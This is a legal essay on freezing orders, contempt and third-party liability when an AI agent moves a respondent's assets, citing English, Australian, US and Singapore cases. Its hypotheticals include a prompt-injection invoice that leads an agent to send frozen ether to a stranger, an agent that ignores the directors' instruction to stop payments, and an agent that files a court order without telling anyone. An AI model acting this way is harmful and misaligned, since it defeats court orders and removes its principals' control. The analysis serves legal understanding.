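Faegre Drinker advise applicants in AI trade secrets cases to draft their orders with AI in mind. An applicant who knows about Company R's agent could likewise ask for a paragraph requiring the company to withdraw the agent's credentials and confirm in writing that it has. This would avoid most of the argument about attribution, because leaving the credentials in place would itself be a breach. The applicant would have to justify departing from the model order, and the judge would want to know how the company would pay its staff in the meantime.

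### An order against the agent's operator

A court can also issue an injunction against the company that operates an agent for its users. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser had an AI agent that could log in to a shopper's Amazon account, compare products and place orders. Amazon's terms required AI agents to identify themselves and to keep to the public parts of the site. Amazon said Comet did neither and that Perplexity ignored several demands to stop.

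On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law*, the order barred Perplexity from accessing Amazon's protected systems "using AI agents" and from using any accounts to let its agents in, and required it to delete the customer data that its agent had collected there. The judge thus treated the agent's visits as Perplexity's own access, although the shoppers had asked for them. *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service?*, a guest post on Eric Goldman's blog, objects that her opinion ignored the one new issue in the case, which was how the law should treat an AI agent acting for a user.

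The injunction never took effect, because Perplexity appealed the next day and obtained stays. On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, vacated the injunction and sent the case back. Mondaq's *Who's Really At The Keyboard?* (2026) explains that the main federal hacking statute concerns access by a person, and the agent was "a tool, not a person, for statutory purposes". The person who accessed Amazon's servers was the shopper, partly because Perplexity's servers had no direct connection to Amazon's. Comet sent what was on the shopper's screen to Perplexity and returned navigation instructions to the shopper's device. Amazon can still pursue other claims, including contract and tort.

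Masnick thinks the hard part of such cases is working out which person did the act. A court dealing with a freezing order need only decide whether the respondent did it. The "tool" reasoning favours the applicant here, because Company R is the user and the agent works with the company's accounts. It also suggests that the provider did not make the transfer, at least where the agent works through the customer's own device. If the agent runs on the provider's servers and signs transactions there, the provider looks less like Perplexity. However, the Ninth Circuit was interpreting a hacking statute, and an English judge hearing a contempt application would not have to follow it. Whether or not it made the transfer, a provider that knows of the order can be liable as a third party for helping to breach it.

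If a court fines Company R for what its agent did, the company may be unable to recover the fine from the agent's provider. Bristows, a UK law firm, warns that customers may have very little recourse under their contracts when an agent does something it was not meant to do.

English lawyers have new guidance on claims of that kind. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that publishes non-binding statements about English law and new technology, issued one on AI harms. The statement, drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, covers liability for non-deliberate harms under private law, the law under which one person compensates another. It does not cover contempt, where the court is enforcing its own order and can impose a penalty even if nobody has lost money. A defendant who took reasonable care will usually defeat a negligence claim, but under *Ready Mixed Concrete* reasonable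 care only reduces a company's penalty for contempt. The statement also excludes respondents who deliberately set up an agent to make forbidden transfers.

### Four transfers from the wallet

In each of the following cases, Company R's agent sends ether worth £250,000 to an outsider. The order forbids the transfer because it exceeds the company's free amount and no exception applies. The dispute is about whether the company made the transfer and how much it was to blame.

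A court can fine a company or seize its assets but cannot imprison it. Under *Attorney General for Tuvalu v Philatelic Distribution Corp* (1990), a director who knows of an order against the company must take reasonable steps to see that the company obeys it, and the court can punish a director who wilfully fails to do so. The maximum prison sentence is two years.

#### A transfer scheduled before the order

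The agent schedules the transfer on Monday, the directors learn of the order on Wednesday and the ether leaves on Friday. Company R is probably in breach, although it might argue that it acted on Monday, when it was free to do so. The disposal took place on Friday, and on Wednesday the company still owned the ether and could have cancelled the transfer.

The answer changes if, by Wednesday, nobody could stop the transfer. For example, the agent might already have locked the ether in a smart contract (a program on the blockchain) that would release it to the outsider on Friday whatever the company did. The company would then have given up control before it knew of the order, and done nothing forbidden afterwards.

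If cancellation was possible, the blame depends on what the directors did in those two days. If they searched for pending payments but missed one that only the agent had recorded, a judge might impose no penalty beyond the applicant's legal costs. If they found the payment and let it go ahead, their conduct is about as serious as ordering it themselves. There would be much less to criticise if they had only ten minutes to act instead of two days.

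#### An agent that ignores a stop instruction

This time the directors immediately tell the agent to make no more payments. Three hours later it sends the ether anyway, perhaps because a separate scheduled job never received the message. *Ready Mixed Concrete* suggests that the company is in breach, and in *Capconvert* the judge gave little weight to a similar explanation. The company would argue that the agent's authority ended when the directors gave the instruction. But the company had left the agent with a working key, and the transfer was the sort of task it used the agent for.

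The instruction still counts in the company's favour when the judge considers the penalty, because it shows an intention to obey. How much it counts depends on whether the directors took other steps, such as removing the agent's access to the key or at least checking that the scheduled jobs had stopped. A director who relied on competent technical advice that turned out to be wrong has probably not failed wilfully, and should not go to prison. A director who sent a single message and did nothing more is at greater risk, especially if the agent had failed to follow instructions before.

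#### Keys that the respondent cannot revoke

Unlike an agent's bank credentials, the key to a self-custodied wallet cannot be cancelled. If the agent may have kept a copy, the only safe course is to move the ether to a new address with a new key. Like swapping the ether for another coin, this may be a forbidden dealing, because the ether is worth more than the free amount. Company R should therefore obtain written agreement from the applicant's lawyers under paragraph 10, or ask the court. The applicant has good reason to agree quickly, since the move protects the assets.

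In some designs the company has no copy of the key, for instance because the agent generated it inside secure hardware from which it cannot be extracted. A later transfer by the agent might still be covered by the words "in any other way". However, in *Sectorguard v Dienne* (2009), a High Court judge accepted that failing to do something impossible is not contempt. That principle applies most easily where a court has ordered someone to do something, but it would be strange to punish Company R for a transfer it had no means of preventing.

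The applicant would look for another way the company could have stopped the transfer. Even if the company had no access to the key, it may have been able to shut down the agent's server or close its account with the model provider. If it could have done either, its failure to act matters to both breach and penalty. If Company R gave up its only copy of the key after learning of the order, giving it up was itself a dealing with the asset, and a judge would treat the company's resulting inability to stop the transfer as an aggravating factor.

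#### A stranger's injected instruction

In a prompt injection attack, a stranger hides an instruction in something the agent will read, such as an invoice or a web page, and the agent follows it as if it came from its principal. Suppose an invoice contains a hidden instruction to send the ether to the stranger's address.

If the stranger had stolen the company's key and signed the transfer, that would be theft and not the company's act. Here the agent signed with the company's key while processing the company's invoices. The closest human parallel is an accounts clerk whom a fraudster tricks into paying a false bill. The clerk was doing their job, so the payment is the company's act even though the company is the victim. By that reasoning, the injected transfer is also a breach. The company could answer that the agent was following the stranger's instructions instead of the company's, so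 the transfer was no more the company's act than if the stranger had used the key. There appears to be no English decision on the point, and a judge could reasonably go either way.

Blame is easier to assess. A company that took ordinary precautions against prompt injection did not intend to disobey the order and has lost £250,000, so a court would have little reason to punish it. The court would be less sympathetic if the company knew the agent was vulnerable and left it in charge of frozen assets. A dishonest respondent could plant the instruction and claim to be a victim. To prove that beyond reasonable doubt, the applicant would need evidence such as the agent's logs, the original invoice or a link between the respondent and the receiving address.

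## What third parties must not do once they know of the order

The model order commands only Company R, but the company's bank, its exchange and the businesses that supply its AI agent must not knowingly help to breach it.

The leading decision is *Z Ltd v A-Z and AA-LL* (1982). The claimant had obtained freezing orders against companies with bank accounts in England. The dispute settled, but the banks still wanted to know how to respond to such orders, so the Court of Appeal gave directions. Lord Denning held that a third party who knows of an order, however innocent, must do what it reasonably can to preserve the assets. The order also permits a bank to refuse its customer's cheques, even though its contract requires it to pay them.

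*Worldwide Mareva Injunctions*, by Malek and Lewis, says that the bank must still follow instructions unless doing so would breach the order. If Company R's agent tells the London bank to pay the usual monthly wages, which the business exception allows, the bank's contract still requires it to pay them.

### Obstruction, not disobedience

A bank that knowingly pays out frozen money obstructs justice by defeating the purpose of the order, whereas a respondent who spends the money disobeys the court. In *Z Ltd*, Eveleigh LJ said that a third party who knows the terms of an order and wilfully helps the respondent to disobey it commits its own contempt. This applies even if the respondent has not had notice of the order. If the London bank receives the order before Company R does, the bank must refuse a forbidden transfer that the agent requests, even though the company could not yet be in contempt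 for requesting it.

Lord Denning also compared the order to the arrest of a ship, which takes effect against the ship itself. Later judges rejected the comparison because a freezing order does not attach to the assets. The rule about third parties still holds, because a person can obstruct a court's order whether or not the applicant has any right over the property.

The rule applies to relatives and friends as well as banks. In *Crystalmews Ltd v Metterick & Ors* (High Court, 2006), a judge had frozen Lee Metterick's assets up to £200 million in a case about an alleged VAT fraud. His solicitors asked for the release of a joint account in Spain so that his wife, Juliet, could finish buying a property there. The other side refused without more details. Ten days later she withdrew €250,589 from the account and completed the purchase.

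Mrs Metterick assumed that an order binds only the people it names, and only once someone has served it on them. Lawrence Collins J held that this was no excuse. She knew about both the order against her husband and a second order against herself when she took the money, and he found her in contempt of both. The same excuse would fail for a software company that knows of an order against its customer.

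### How careless a bank can be

Eveleigh LJ did not think a bank should have to guarantee that nobody breaches the order. The bank might need long inquiries to find out whether it held anything for the respondent. If the order had a maximum sum, the bank might also have to compare balances across several accounts, and perhaps with other banks, before each payment. He called this "an impossible situation". He thought a careless or even reckless bank is not in contempt unless its indifference is so extreme that it amounts to defiance of the court.

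*A bank can be in contempt of court for breaching the terms*, an article by the Australian law firm HWL Ebsworth, quotes a similar statement by Lord Hope in *Attorney General v Punch* (2002). He said that a third party must have intended to interfere with the administration of justice to be in contempt, and that this intention must be proved to the criminal standard. *Varma v Atkinson* shows that a respondent has less protection.

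Colman J was stricter in *Z Bank v D1* (1994), where a bank had made transfers in breach of a freezing order. He thought that a bank that made a single mistake and then tried to correct it might deserve no penalty, but that a bank whose very culpable negligence led to many breaches involving large sums should often face a serious one. He authorised the seizure of the bank's own funds up to the amount it had transferred, but suspended the seizure for a limited time so that the bank could replace the money.

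These views overlap, because a bank that keeps making the same mistake after learning about it may well have become indifferent in the way Eveleigh LJ described. An automated system's second failure is therefore much more serious than its first. Suppose the London bank blocks Company R's online access but overlooks the separate connection the company's agent uses. The first transfer is probably an accident. If the bank then learns of the connection and doesn't block it, a judge could infer that the bank no longer cares whether it obeys the court.

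### No duty of care to the applicant

In January 2001 Customs and Excise, the British tax authority responsible for VAT, obtained freezing orders against two companies with accounts at Barclays. The High Court's *Commissioners of Customs & Excise v Barclays Bank Plc* sets out what happened next:

| | Brightstar Systems | Doveblue |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum sum | £1,800,000 | £3,928,130 |
| Order reached Barclays by fax | 29 January, 12.33 | 30 January, 11.38 |
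| Money left the account | About 14.30 | About 14.00 |
| Amount lost, including charges | £1,240,570 | £1,064,289 |
| Amount later recovered from the account | £563,124 | £130,631 |

Barclays blamed "operator error" for the Brightstar payments. Doveblue used Faxpay, a system that let customers send payment instructions to the bank's payment centre without going through a branch. Staff were still removing Doveblue's access when the money left. Barclays tried to recall it, but the receiving banks refused. An AI agent's direct connection to a bank could cause the same problem, because blocking an account in one system does not necessarily block every route to it.

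Customs sued Barclays for negligence. It argued that the loss was foreseeable, that Barclays knew Customs was relying on it, and that a bank with systems for stopping payments could do so fairly easily. Without a duty of care, Customs would have no remedy except contempt proceedings, which might not recover the money. The High Court rejected the claim, the Court of Appeal allowed it, and in 2006 the House of Lords restored the High Court's decision (HSF Kramer, 2006). A bank that accidentally pays out frozen money does not have to compensate the applicant, though it is in contempt if it knowingly helps to breach the order.

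Lord Hoffmann reasoned that a court order carries its own remedies and that judges cannot derive a separate duty of care from it. Barclays had to freeze the accounts because it owed a duty to the court, not to Customs. The applicant therefore bears the loss when an honest bank makes a mistake. But the bank has not agreed to protect the applicant and cannot refuse to receive the order.

A Hong Kong court followed the decision in *Grasberg Capital Asia v Bank of Communications*. The freezing order in that case was in Hong Kong's standard form, according to a note on JD Supra, a legal publishing site. The note advises banks to have proper systems for freezing accounts and to look for the respondent's money even if the order does not name an account. It adds that carelessness might sometimes justify punishment for contempt, although proceedings against banks are rare.

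A wallet company or an agent's host that tried to comply and failed could rely on the same reasoning. The decision does not protect anyone who deliberately joins in a breach. The applicant may be able to sue that person for conspiracy, and Lewis Nedas Law report that the Babanaft proviso is no defence to such a claim.

### The meaning of "assist" and "permit"

Paragraph 17 of the model order warns that anyone notified of the order must not "knowingly" assist in or permit a breach. Assisting in a breach and permitting one are different kinds of conduct.

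Assisting means doing something that helps the respondent breach the order, such as sending the money or signing a transfer. A third party can assist a breach even if it could not have prevented it. If two banks could each make a forbidden payment, the one that makes it cannot defend itself by showing that the other would have done so. The help must still be wilful, so a supplier who does not know about the breach is not assisting it, even if its service is useful to the respondent.

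In *Templeton Insurance Ltd v Thomas and Another* (2013), the Court of Appeal defined permitting a breach as letting it happen when one could have stopped it. A court had frozen the assets of a company, Motorcare. As Macfarlanes describe the allegations, its director and a shareholder with half the shares set up a new company within a week and moved the whole business to it. They transferred no money or physical property, and argued that the goodwill they had moved was not an asset. The Court of Appeal rejected that argument.

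In the High Court case *Barclays Bank PLC v Dylan* (2024), where both sides agreed on the legal principles, Rajah J quoted the court's definition of "permit". A person permits a breach by standing by when the act "can only take place with his wilful forbearance". The person must therefore have the power to stop the breach, and "wilful" means they must also know what is happening and choose not to intervene.

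On a strict reading, the word "only" makes the test narrow. Suppose a company can block one route by which Company R's agent sends ether, but the agent can immediately use another. The transfer can go ahead whether or not the company blocks that route, so failing to block it would not count as permitting the breach. The company could still be assisting the breach if it knowingly handled the transfer.

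Lord Denning's statement that a third party must do what it reasonably can to preserve the assets may support a wider duty, for example to block one route for moving them even if others remain. But a judge is unlikely to read the word "permit" broadly to punish a third party.

### What the model order gives third parties

Two paragraphs protect banks from some of the difficulties Eveleigh LJ described. Paragraph 18 lets a bank exercise set-off, which means deducting what a customer owes it from what it owes the customer. The customer's debt must arise from a facility, such as an overdraft, that the bank granted before it was notified of the order. If Company R had owed the London bank £50,000 on an earlier overdraft, the bank could take that sum from the £700,000 in the account.

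Under paragraph 19, a bank need not ask how the respondent will use a withdrawal that "appears to be permitted". If the agent requests a payroll payment of the usual size, the bank does not have to check that the employees exist. The bank could rely on the paragraph much less if the agent asked to send £400,000 to a newly opened account at a crypto exchange.

Both paragraphs mention only banks. An exchange that has lent money against Company R's coins, or a custodian that receives withdrawal requests from Company R's agent, may face the same problems but cannot safely assume that the wording covers it. Either can ask the applicant's lawyers to agree to similar wording, or ask the court to add it. An applicant who expects to notify an exchange or custodian would save time by including that wording in the draft order and explaining it to the judge.

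The applicant's undertaking to pay third parties' reasonable costs has a similar purpose. Before *Z Ltd*, a court had held that a port authority required to detain a ship under a freezing order was entitled to an indemnity. Malek and Lewis think a court would probably imply the undertaking even if the applicant did not give it expressly. Barclays asked Customs for £150 for each order that the bank had failed to carry out properly.

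The applicant's lawyers must also give a copy of the order to anyone they notify, and take reasonable steps to tell them in writing if it ceases to have effect. Without that notice, a provider that has suspended an agent's access would continue to block payments that its customer is free to make.

### Handing assets to the respondent

A third party that holds Company R's property does not breach the order by returning it to Company R, unless the third party has notice that Company R will probably dispose of it in breach of the order. Farrer, in *Hold it right there*, explains that the Court of Appeal drew this limit in *Law Society v Shanks* (1988) and *Bank Mellat v Kazmi* (1989). The property still belongs to Company R, and the order still applies to it.

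Suppose Company R keeps ether with an exchange, and the company's agent asks to withdraw the coins to the company's own wallet. If the exchange has no reason to expect a further transfer, it can argue that it is only returning the company's property. The argument is weaker if the wallet's public history shows that the agent sends every deposit to an outsider within minutes. The withdrawal might also count as removing assets from England, depending on where a court decides the coins are.

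A bank can be in contempt even for moving frozen money to an account that pays more interest. In a 2007 case, Lloyds TSB transferred the balance of a customer's frozen current account to two higher-interest accounts. The bank wanted to monitor his spending, and he agreed to the transfer, but nobody told the prosecutor or the court. McCombe J held that this was a forbidden dealing because it replaced a clearly identified debt with one that was harder to find. He accepted that the bank had good intentions and had caused no loss, but found it in contempt because it had acted deliberately and taken the risk of interfering with justice.

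This finding is hard to reconcile with Lord Hope's requirement of an intention to interfere with justice. It is also a limited precedent for ordinary freezing orders, because the High Court's judgment in *Revenue & Customs Prosecution Office v Lloyds* concerned a restraint order in criminal proceedings, and Farrer notes that the only issue left by then was who should pay the costs. The decision is still a warning that a custodian or an agent's host should get the applicant's written agreement or the court's permission before moving a respondent's coins to a "safe" address, because the applicant may be watching the old one.

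### Australia and the United States

Australian law is close to English law. In *Cardile v LED Builders* (1999), a majority of the High Court of Australia said that the contempt power extends to third parties who are not bound by an order but whose conduct obstructs the course of justice. The case concerned freezing orders made directly against people who were not defendants to the original claim. HWL Ebsworth report that a New South Wales court later approved Eveleigh LJ's account of knowing assistance. The same court suggested that a bank's contempt would not by itself entitle the applicant to damages.

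Under Rule 65(d)(2) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, an injunction from an American federal court binds the following people if they have actual notice of it: the parties; their officers, agents, servants, employees and attorneys; and anyone else "in active concert or participation" with them. An active helper is therefore bound by the injunction itself, whereas a third party in England is not bound by the order but is answerable for obstructing it.

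The results are often the same in both countries. A bank that knowingly makes a forbidden payment for a defendant has little chance of avoiding liability in either. The results could differ for someone who merely stands by, such as a company that is able to block a transfer but takes no part in it. The American rule requires active concert or participation and does not separately mention permitting a breach, so that company has a better argument in America that the injunction does not bind it.

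### The companies behind an AI agent

The rule is easiest to apply to Company R's bank, because the agent can only request a payment and the bank makes it. A bank that knows of the order and knowingly makes a forbidden payment, even on instructions from software, is assisting the breach. It is also permitting the breach, since nothing can leave the account without the bank. An exchange that holds the company's coins is in much the same position, but it must also watch trades inside the account, since a swap can itself be a forbidden dealing.

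#### Stablecoin issuers

Some issuers of stablecoins (coins such as Tether that track the value of a currency) can block particular addresses from sending them, even though the issuers do not hold the addresses' keys. In *Bruce Cohn v. Anna Popescu, et al* (2025), a case in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Texas, the claimant said a person he met on a dating website had persuaded him to send more than $2.4 million to a fake trading platform. His investigator traced the money to six addresses holding USDC, a stablecoin issued by Circle.

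On 23 May 2025 the judge granted a temporary restraining order freezing the addresses. Cohn reported that Circle then blocked the addresses, and in June the judge extended the freeze until trial. The claim was for particular stolen assets, which made it more like a proprietary claim than an ordinary claim for money. The later order used the language of active concert and also prohibited any entity that received a copy of the order from disturbing the assets. The judge did not discuss whether Circle would have been bound if it had merely declined to act.

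An English court would have to decide whether an issuer that leaves an address unblocked is permitting transfers from it. The applicant would say that Circle can block the coins, so they move only because Circle chooses not to. Circle could answer that it does not take part in each transfer and that *Templeton* concerned people inside a company, who had much closer control. The applicant has the better argument once Circle knows the exact address and the terms of the order, because blocking the address would then be fairly simple. If Circle knew only the respondent's name, it would not be choosing to let a particular transfer through. If Circle exchanged the coins for dollars at the respondent's request, it would be making the payment itself, much like a bank.

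None of this helps with Company R's ether, because ether has no issuer that can block an address. If the agent exchanged the ether for USDC, the trade might breach the order, but the applicant could then notify USDC's issuer.

#### Wallet software makers

In February 2022 an Ontario judge granted a Mareva injunction in a lawsuit by Ottawa residents over the truckers' protest in their city. The injunction covered cryptocurrency donated to the protesters. Nunchuk, which makes software for self-custodied bitcoin wallets, received the order and replied publicly that it held no keys and collected no identifying information beyond email addresses. It said it therefore could not freeze its users' assets, prevent them from moving or know what they were worth.

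If those facts are right, Nunchuk's answer is sound under the English test. A user could sign a transfer without the company, so the transfer did not depend on the company letting it through. Supplying the software before it knew of the order was not wilful help with a later breach. However, this answer would not protect every company that calls itself a software provider, because it depends on how the wallet works. If a wallet needs the provider's signature as well as the user's, a provider that knowingly signs a forbidden transfer is assisting. If the provider only relays signed transfers to the blockchain, it may still be assisting, although refusing would achieve little if the agent could send them through someone else.

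The case is harder if the maker of Company R's wallet might be able to send out a software update that stops it from signing. The company could often avoid this by loading its key into another program, so the maker would not have the complete power to prevent transfers that *Templeton* seems to require. A judge is also unlikely to hold the maker in contempt for not sending an update that might lock out other users.

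#### Agent hosts and model developers

An agent host runs the agent's program on its own computers. The host's legal position depends mainly on where the wallet key is and what the host knows. If the only key is on the host's server and the host knows that the agent is about to send frozen ether, letting the program run would probably be permitting the breach, because the transfer can't happen otherwise. The host could suspend the program while it asked the applicant's lawyers what to do, though this might also delay wages and other payments that the order allows.

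By contrast, a host that knows only that Company R is subject to an order may not know that the company's agent has a wallet, or be able to tell a forbidden payment from an ordinary one. Eveleigh LJ's concern about endless inquiries applies at least as strongly to a host as to a bank, because a bank normally knows what its customers hold. The applicant can improve its position by identifying the account, the wallet address and the transfer it fears.

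Suspending a program is much safer than deleting it. The host's server might hold the only copy of the key, and deleting that copy would mean no one could ever move the ether again. A host that did this deliberately, knowing of the order, would destroy the value the court was trying to preserve.

The developer of the language model is further from the payment. If the agent sends requests to a model on the developer's servers, the developer supplies text that the agent uses to decide what to do, while other software holds the key and signs. The developer might be able to close Company R's account, but the company could connect the agent to another model and still make the transfer. It is less clear whether supplying the text counts as assisting, and no court appears to have decided the question. The developer would have to know of the order and that its model was being used for a forbidden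 transfer, which it will rarely know unless the applicant identifies the account.

If the developer also hosts the agent or stores its credentials, it should expect a court to treat it as a host. A developer that has published its model for anyone to download cannot stop Company R's copy from running, and it does nothing after learning of the order that could help with a transfer.

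## What counts as notice when software receives the order

Banks and agent hosts are answerable only for what they do once they know of the order. Company R will want to argue the same if it pays money out before anyone there has heard of the order. In older cases, a person had usually learned of the order by letter or telephone, but an order can now arrive in an inbox that only an AI agent reads.

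### Four meanings of notice

Lawyers use "notice" to mean service on the respondent, notification of a third party, knowledge of the order, or knowledge that a particular transfer would breach it.

Service means delivering the order to the respondent by a method that the court's rules or the judge allow. To have an English court punish a breach, the applicant must normally show that the order was served personally. For a company, that means leaving it with a person in a senior position, so giving it to an AI agent would not be enough. The judge can allow another method, such as email to a stated address, or dispense with personal service.

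An applicant can notify a third party without any of this formality. The bank in *Z Bank v D1* made much the same mistake as Mrs Metterick. It kept operating the account because it thought an order affected it only if it was named in the order or served with it, according to *Z Bank -v- D1 And Others*, a case note from the barristers' chambers 7KBW.

A respondent can know of an order before service, for example by being in court when the judge grants it, and can also be validly served without learning of it. In *Cuciurean v Secretary of State for Transport* (2021), a protester had entered land covered by an injunction against "persons unknown". The Court of Appeal held that the applicant had served the order in the way the judge specified and did not have to prove that the protester knew its terms. A judge might be less willing to apply that reasoning to a named company that the applicant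 could have served by hand.

Under *Varma v Atkinson*, a respondent can be in contempt for a transfer without realising that it breaches the order. The respondent must still know the facts that make it a breach, according to Witan Solicitors' guide to civil proceedings, *Contempt of Court*. Albion Chambers' *Contempt of Court* adds that the act must be deliberate, not inadvertent. New Law Journal's *Contempt of court* (2011) reports a High Court judge's reasoning in *Masri v Consolidated Contractors* (2011). He thought orders would lose much of their force if applicants had to prove that a respondent believed the act was a breach, because the respondent might have believed otherwise on the basis of convenient but plainly wrong advice.

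If Company R's finance director approves a £250,000 transfer of ether because she misreads the order as covering only bank accounts, her mistake is no defence. She has a better argument if a faulty price feed shows the company's ether as worth £600,000 when it is worth £300,000, because on the facts as she understood them the company could have spent the money.

Third parties have more protection, because they must also intend to help defeat the order.

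| | Respondent | Third party |
|---|---|---|
| Service | Normally required, unless the judge dispenses with it | Not required |
| Notification | No substitute for service unless the judge allows it | The usual source of knowledge, in any form |
| Knowledge of the order | Generally required, though authorised service may be enough | Required |
| Knowledge about the transfer | Must know the facts, but need not realise they amount to a breach | Must know the facts and wilfully help |

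### How a company comes to know something

A company knows things only through people, so a court has to decide whose knowledge counts as the company's. In *Meridian Global Funds v Securities Commission* (1995), a New Zealand statute required investors to disclose a large shareholding as soon as they knew they had it. Meridian's chief investment officer had bought such a stake without telling the board. The Privy Council held that his knowledge counted as Meridian's. Lord Hoffmann reasoned that a court must look at the purpose of the rule to decide whose knowledge it was meant to cover. If only the board's knowledge counted, a company could delay disclosure if its board paid less attention to its investment managers.

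Notifying a bank of a freezing order is meant to stop money before it leaves. On Lord Hoffmann's approach, the bank is probably aware of the order when the staff who deal with court documents or block accounts know of it. A receptionist who signs for a sealed envelope would not make the bank aware of its contents, but the bank would be taking a risk if it left the envelope at the front desk for a week.

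Knowledge is harder to prove when one employee knows about the order and another makes the payment. In *Armstrong v Strain* (1951), the owner of a bungalow knew about its history of subsidence, but the estate agent who praised it to the buyers did not. The buyers sued for fraud and lost, because neither man had been dishonest and the court would not combine one man's knowledge with the other's statement. By the same reasoning, a bank has not wilfully helped to breach an order if its lawyers know about the order but not the payment, and its clerk makes the payment without knowing about the order. An applicant would need to show that someone knew about both, or that managers deliberately kept the clerk from learning about the order.

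Company R would find it harder to rely on this reasoning, because *Ready Mixed Concrete* suggests that an employee's forbidden payment is the company's own act. The applicant does not have to prove that either the directors or the employee intended to disobey.

Under English law, a bank has as long as its staff reasonably need to identify the accounts and block them, with no fixed time limit, because a third party is in contempt only if it wilfully helps to breach the order. A payment that leaves while staff are working on the order is not a contempt. If the bank could block every account in seconds but its staff put the order aside until the next day, the delay would start to look wilful. In the Customs case, the money left Barclays about two hours after each fax, and the House of Lords did not have to decide whether a quicker bank would have stopped it.

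### Whether a principal knows what its agent has read

Suppose an AI agent has replaced the bookkeeper who used to open Company R's post. The order arrives by email. The agent files it under "legal", tells nobody, and then makes a payment the order forbids.

If the bookkeeper had done this, the company could hardly have denied that it knew of the order. The law generally treats what an agent learns while doing the principal's business as known to the principal, at least where the agent's job includes receiving that information and passing it on. The argument for applying this rule to software is that Company R gave the software the bookkeeper's job and gets the same benefit from it. Otherwise, the company could make itself immune to court orders by replacing her with software. Lord Hoffmann's worry about inattentive boards applies here too. A log may also prove exactly when the software opened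 the email, which is better evidence than an applicant usually has about an employee.

Several arguments count against treating the company as having notice. The principal is treated as knowing what a human agent learns partly because the agent has a duty to report it, and software has no legal duties. Contempt can lead to prison, so courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt of what a person knew, and Company R's directors did not know about the order. It is also unclear what it would mean for the agent to know about it. A spam filter scans every email a company receives, yet nobody thinks the company therefore knows what is in them all. An AI agent can do much more with the text, but it may have processed only the first page of a long attachment, or lost the email from its working memory before it made the payment.

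The comparison with the spam filter is weaker if the company told the agent to read legal correspondence and decide what to do about it. An English judge would probably be more willing to treat that company as knowing of the order than a company whose agent only sorted invoices and came across the order by chance. No English court appears to have decided the point.

A judge may not have to decide whether to impute the agent's knowledge to the company. English law treats people as knowing a fact if they strongly suspect it and deliberately avoid finding out. That rule would cover a director who expects a freezing order and tells the agent not to forward anything from the applicant's lawyers. If the judge had authorised service at the email address the agent reads, the applicant might not need to prove knowledge. Imputation therefore matters most where the company acted honestly and the applicant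 did not serve the order properly.

The provider is in a different position because the agent was reading Company R's mail on Company R's behalf. The provider's servers may hold a copy of the order, along with millions of other documents processed by its customers' agents. A court is unlikely to treat the provider as knowing what is in all of them. But if an automated check flags the email and one of the provider's staff reads it, the provider knows about the order in the ordinary way.

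### *Quoine* and the programmer's knowledge

The best-known decision on the state of mind behind a program is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange on which B2C2 traded using software. In April 2017 a fault cut the exchange off from outside prices. B2C2's program could not find enough market data to calculate a price, so it offered ether at a fallback price of 10 bitcoins each, about 250 times the market rate. Quoine's system automatically bought ether at that price to close out some customers' positions. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

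Quoine argued that its customers had traded by mistake and that B2C2 knew it, which could make the contracts invalid. But no human at either company knew about the trades when the programs made them, so the trial judge looked at what B2C2's programmer had in mind. SCL's *What is the difference between a cryptocurrency trading platform and a kitchen blender?* quotes the passage that limits this inquiry to what he was thinking when he wrote the relevant part of the program.

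The Court of Appeal extended the period to cover the programmer's knowledge from the time of programming until the contract was formed, according to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading*. It asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would ever accept the offer, and whether he had acted to take advantage of that. Clifford Chance's *Singapore Court of Appeal Allows Claims Against Cryptocurrency Exchange* (2020) reports that the majority found he lacked the necessary knowledge, so B2C2 kept its trades.

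This approach works when a person has chosen the behaviour in dispute. B2C2's programmer picked the price of 10 bitcoins, so the court could ask him why. Both judgments concerned a deterministic program, which Clifford Chance define as one that always gives the same output for the same input and cannot develop its own responses to changing conditions. An agent built on a language model usually has some randomness in its output and can respond to situations nobody anticipated. Its response to a court order comes from its training on a vast amount of text, its instructions and whatever else it has recently read.

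It is also unclear who the programmer is. The model's developer trained it months before the order existed and has probably never heard of Company R. The host wrote the software that connects the model to the company's accounts. An employee of Company R may have typed the instruction to keep suppliers paid. If a judge considered each of them separately, the judge would find that none knew about the order, and *Quoine* would then support the company's denial.

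The longer period chosen by the Court of Appeal gives an applicant some help. By analogy, a judge would consider what the person running the agent learned at any time before the transfer, so a director who heard about the order on Wednesday could not rely on having set up the agent in January. The longer period does not help the applicant if only the agent ever saw the order.

Lord Mance, who dissented in *Quoine*, would have asked how a reasonable trader would have reacted to the prices at the time. A similar test for Company R would depend on what a reasonable employee would have understood from the email. This test suits a learning system better because nobody has to find a programmer. But it would make the company liable for what it should have known, which is a negligence standard and a poor fit for contempt. *Quoine* was also a contract case, and it does not bind an English court.

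### The Law Commission's recommendations

In November 2025 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform in England and Wales, recommended new rules on contempt. Under its test for breach of an order, as set out in the Law Commission's *Summary of Contempt of Court Report (Part 1) on Liability* (2025), the respondent must have breached the order after someone had served and publicised it in accordance with the court's rules and directions. The court must also have given the respondent a contempt warning, with an exception for some sealed orders. These elements need proof beyond reasonable doubt. The respondent could then escape liability by proving one of three defences on the balance of probabilities:

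- The conduct that breached the order was accidental.
- The respondent did not realise it was a breach because of an innocent mistake of fact, which does not include a mistake about the order's terms.
- The respondent did not know of the order, and either the court had announced it orally in the respondent's absence or it bound the whole world.

The summary does not list the respondent's knowledge among the things the applicant must prove, but the test in the Commission's announcement, *New framework to modernise contempt of court laws*, requires that the person "was aware that a breach would be a contempt". The two versions are consistent if the warning makes the respondent aware, but they could produce different results if only software receives it.

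Suppose a judge allows service by email to Company R's accounts address, the agent files the order without anyone else reading it, and the company makes a forbidden payment. Under the summary's wording, the applicant has proved everything necessary. The company cannot plead ignorance of the order, because that defence is not available to the named respondent of a written order. It would struggle to call the payment accidental, because the agent selected the supplier and the amount. It might argue that it made a mistake of fact in believing there was no order, but a court is unlikely to accept that when the Commission has deliberately kept the defence of ignorance so narrow. Under the announcement's wording, the company could answer that nobody there was aware of the order or the payment.

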